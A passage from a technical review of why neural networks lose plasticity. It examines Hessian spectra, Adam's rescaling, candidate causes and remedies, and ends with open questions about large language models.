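Estimating how far down the spectrum there is still something to learn requires the curvature as well as the gradient. At a distance x from the minimum along an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ, the slope uᵀg is λx and the excess loss is ½λx², so training can still remove a loss of (uᵀg)²/(2λ) in that direction. The gradient's direction is therefore a poor guide to what is left to learn, since the same slope means more removable loss in a flatter direction. A slope of 0.01 corresponds to a removable loss of 0.00005 where the curvature is 1, and 0.05 where it is 0.001.

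In the language model that Meterez and colleagues trained, the removable loss per direction, measured with the Gauss-Newton matrix, fell with rank i only as about i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). With an exponent of −0.15, the flatter directions, ranked from 1 million to 10 million, would contain about 44% of the squared gradient in all directions ranked from 100,000 to 10 million, but about 88% of the removable loss. Measured with the Hessian, the removable loss fell faster, as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.6), but the flatter directions would still contain more than 70% of it.

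Many theoretical analyses assume an exponent above 1, in which case a limited number of directions would account for nearly all the removable loss. Meterez and colleagues found exponents below 1, at least in the part of the tail they could resolve. Their values are rough because they had to smooth a cumulative curve heavily and then differentiate it.

A network can therefore learn in directions with small eigenvalues. A direction with zero curvature in the Gauss-Newton matrix also has zero slope, but in the measured tail both were above zero, and training along those directions could still remove a lot of loss. It makes sense that this loss remained at the end of training, since gradient descent reduces error along high-curvature directions first.

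Both findings are compatible with the learning threshold of Prakash and colleagues, which depends on the number of steps, but they rule out the idea that learning needs only the few large eigenvalues that survive spectral collapse. However, Song and colleagues and Meterez and colleagues both continued training on the same data, so neither experiment involved a change of task.

### How Adam moves the threshold

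The learning threshold of about −ln γ/(ηK), where γ is the share of the error that may remain after K steps, applies to the eigenvalues of H under plain gradient descent. Adam's step is −ηP⁻¹g, where P is the diagonal matrix of Adam's estimates of gradient size, so the eigenvalues of P⁻¹H must pass the threshold instead.

Two parameters that do not interact might have curvatures of 1 and 0.001 and typical gradients of the same sizes. Adam's rescaling gives both a curvature of 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, less than 0.01% of the error then remains along either after 1,000 steps, whereas plain gradient descent would leave 99% along the flatter one. Counting small eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian would wrongly class the flatter parameter as nearly unable to learn under Adam.

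Song and colleagues measured the strength of this effect by computing an effective learning rate, the rate plain gradient descent would need to move the weights equally far along a given part of the gradient. The table shows averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-data training for the sentence classifier. The nominal learning rate was 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

| | Steepest two directions | All other directions |
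|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

With these rates, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the threshold formula gives a smallest learnable eigenvalue of 0.23 for gradient descent and about 0.0009 for Adam with momentum. This is only a rough guide, because the effective rate is an average weighted toward the directions with the largest gradients, and the flattest directions may move much less than they would at that rate.

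Adam also cannot remove every flat direction, because it rescales individual parameters and not combinations of them. In the two-weight network at (1,1), both weights always receive the same gradient, so Adam divides both by the same number and the direction (1,−1) stays flat. Something similar may happen at larger scale in language models, where Adam's rescaling only multiplied the tail of the spectrum by a constant.

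Adam can damage a network when the task changes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained a network to memorise random labels for MNIST images and then kept replacing the labels. With default settings, Adam soon became unstable and left most of the ReLU units inactive. By default, it averages gradients over about 10 steps but squared gradients over about 1,000, so if a weight's gradient jumps from almost nothing to a steady value when a task begins, Adam's step grows to more than six times its normal size within about a dozen steps. Increasing the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update and updating the average of squared gradients faster fixed the problem. Networks can therefore lose plasticity because the optimiser's averages still reflect the old task, although the damage may then show up in the Hessian.

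### Testing the proposed causes

Prakash and colleagues report that the spectrum collapses before learning fails, but this order is weak evidence that the collapse causes the failure. The same weights determine both the spectrum at the start of a task and how well the network learns the task, so anything that damages the weights could affect both. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical. Lewandowski and colleagues say they do not know what makes networks lose curvature.

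Lyle and colleagues tested proposed causes of this kind on the assumption that a real cause should relate to plasticity in the same way across different learning problems. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents to predict the rewards of their actions from MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Each agent's training targets came partly from an older copy of its own network, so the targets kept changing as the agent learned. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions of the images and recorded the remaining loss. A lower loss meant higher plasticity.

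They checked four candidate causes: the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features, and the share of inactive units. For each one, they found a learning problem in which it correlated positively with plasticity and another in which it correlated negatively. Networks with larger weights lost more plasticity on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on MNIST. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign of the correlation depended on how the agent earned rewards. Most of the correlations were also weak.

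This is good evidence that none of these properties alone explains the loss of plasticity, but weaker evidence that a property plays no part, because a property can contribute to the loss and still fail the test. For example, inactive units block gradients and so keep weights from growing. In a problem where many units become inactive, the networks with small weights may be the ones that have lost the most plasticity, even if large weights also do harm.

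Lyle and colleagues favour an explanation based on the loss landscape, but their evidence for it comes from separate experiments, and they did not apply the same test to curvature. Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, and found that the rank of the Hessian predicted later learning less well than a measure based on gradients.

### Sharper or flatter

The curvature changes that Lyle and colleagues report also look different from spectral collapse. They compared a network trained on changing targets with a copy that took random steps of the same length, and measured the Hessian for the task of moving the network's outputs by random amounts. The largest eigenvalues grew in both networks, but much faster with gradient training. In the gradient-trained network, the gradients of different examples also began to conflict, which did not happen with random steps.

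When saved copies of a network were trained on new targets, copies from later in training learned more slowly but did not get stuck at a high loss. Their learning curves were also more erratic. The loss sometimes rose after a step even on the batch used to compute that step's gradient, a sign that the steps were too long for the curvature.

Learning along a flat direction can slow either because its eigenvalue shrinks or because the largest eigenvalue grows. Suppose a network has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 and trains with a learning rate of η = 1. After 100 steps, almost none of the error along the flatter direction remains. If the larger eigenvalue rises to 100, training is stable only with η below 0.02. With η = 0.01, about 90% of the error along the flatter direction remains after 100 steps, although the curvature there has not changed. When the learning rate is well tuned, how fast the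 network learns along a direction therefore depends on the ratio of that direction's eigenvalue to the largest one.

Lewandowski and colleagues counted how many eigenvalues make up 99% of the total, but this count can fall because a few directions have become much sharper, without any loss of curvature elsewhere. For example, a spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and ten of 10 has a count of 999. If the ten large ones grow to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the count drops to 10. Prakash and colleagues avoid this problem by counting eigenvalues above a fixed threshold, and their plots show the middle of the spectrum emptying out. The two accounts may describe different networks, or different parts of the same spectrum.

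Lyle and colleagues also compared remedies across four network types, including a small transformer. Layer normalisation and predicting a distribution over values instead of a single number preserved plasticity best. Weight decay, random weight perturbations and resetting the last layer helped less. They see this as support for their explanation, because researchers expect the two best remedies to smooth the loss landscape. Layer normalisation improved a standard agent on most of 57 Atari games, but they caution that better plasticity may not be the reason.

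### Several causes at once

Later work attributes the loss of plasticity to several mechanisms. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) examines three and argues that they can act independently: a shift in the inputs that units receive, units that saturate and stop passing gradients, and growing weights. In one test, weight decay kept the weights from growing, but the network still got worse because the inputs to its units had shifted. Such a shift can make units inactive, or it can leave ReLU units permanently on, so that they behave like linear units. Weight growth is often strongest in networks with layer normalisation, so a remedy for one problem can make another worse. According to Prakash and colleagues, this work found layer normalisation combined with L2 regularisation highly effective, but when Prakash and colleagues ran their own comparison, the combination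 failed on Permuted MNIST.

These mechanisms could all slow learning through their effect on curvature. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists curvature among four ways in which growing weights may do harm. The others are saturated units or outputs, gradients that are sparse or point in similar directions, and a change in the effective learning rate. Prakash and colleagues go further, arguing that the various explanations are aspects of spectral collapse. The effects on the Gauss-Newton matrix and the gradient are easy to work out in simple cases, and they differ.

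| Change in the network | Gauss-Newton eigenvalues | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Some units inactive on all new inputs | zero for the weights of those units | zero for the same weights |
| Weights before a normalisation layer ten times larger | 100 times smaller | ten times smaller |
| Output probabilities close to 0 or 1 | close to zero | close to zero if the answers are right, large if they are wrong |
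| Weights larger, without normalisation | largest eigenvalue grows | usually grows |

The second row follows because normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it, so L(cw) = L(w) for any positive c. Differentiating this shows that the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w, and the Hessian is 1/c² times the Hessian at w. If the weights grow tenfold, the same learning rate produces a step a tenth as long on weights ten times larger, so the relative change is a hundredth of what it was. The network learns slowly and its spectrum has shrunk, but it has not lost any directions. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold for those weights would restore its speed.

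A higher learning rate would not help weights whose gradient is exactly zero. Overconfident outputs are a different problem, because their gradient can be large while the eigenvalues are tiny. A shrunken spectrum is thus a symptom shared by at least three problems that need different remedies. It is reasonable to call the shrunken spectrum the cause of lost plasticity where the eigenvalues directly set the speed of learning, as with squared error and a nearly linear network. It explains less about how the network got into that state.

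### Changing the spectrum but not the function

One can separate curvature from the other changes that training causes by altering a network's spectrum while keeping its outputs the same. Rosati and colleagues did something close to this for safety reasons. They altered the singular values of some weight matrices in pretrained models, which increased the largest Hessian eigenvalue without changing what the models compute. Fine-tuning then became slower.

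This is the most direct evidence that the spectrum can control learning speed. The model's knowledge and features were essentially the same before and after, so the slower learning must have come from how the weights represented them. A knowledgeable attacker can undo the effect, a limit that Rosati and colleagues prove for such defences.

However, the intervention increased the largest eigenvalues, whereas in spectral collapse the small and medium ones shrink. The result shows that the ratio between eigenvalues matters, which supports the argument about sharper directions better than it supports Prakash and colleagues' account. It also shows only that a change in curvature is enough to slow learning. Testing whether this is what happens when a network loses plasticity during ordinary training would require changing the spectrum of a network that has already lost plasticity and checking whether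 it recovers.

### Language models

There is little evidence on whether any of this applies to large language models. Prakash and colleagues have not tested any, but they expect that their penalty would have to be limited to selected parts of such a model. Experiments on network size are somewhat encouraging, but the networks tested were far smaller than current models. Lyle and colleagues found that wider networks usually lost less plasticity, though the widest network that fitted on one GPU still lost some on simple image tasks. Lewandowski and colleagues found that more width or depth only delayed the loss.

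The kind of training may matter more than the size. Lyle and colleagues note that networks lose plasticity most reliably when the correct answers for the same inputs keep changing, so that the network has to overwrite its earlier predictions. They contrast this with pretraining in large models, which often makes later learning faster. Most fine-tuning adds new text without contradicting the old text, so a language model may go through many rounds before it loses much plasticity. A long series of contradictory instructions or changing rewards would be a harder test.

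The most relevant result for language models is still Han and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay helps, but they did not report Hessian spectra. Meterez and colleagues found that the spectra were stable late in pretraining, but they measured them on the kind of text the model was already training on. The collapse that Prakash and colleagues describe appears on a new task after a long series of others.
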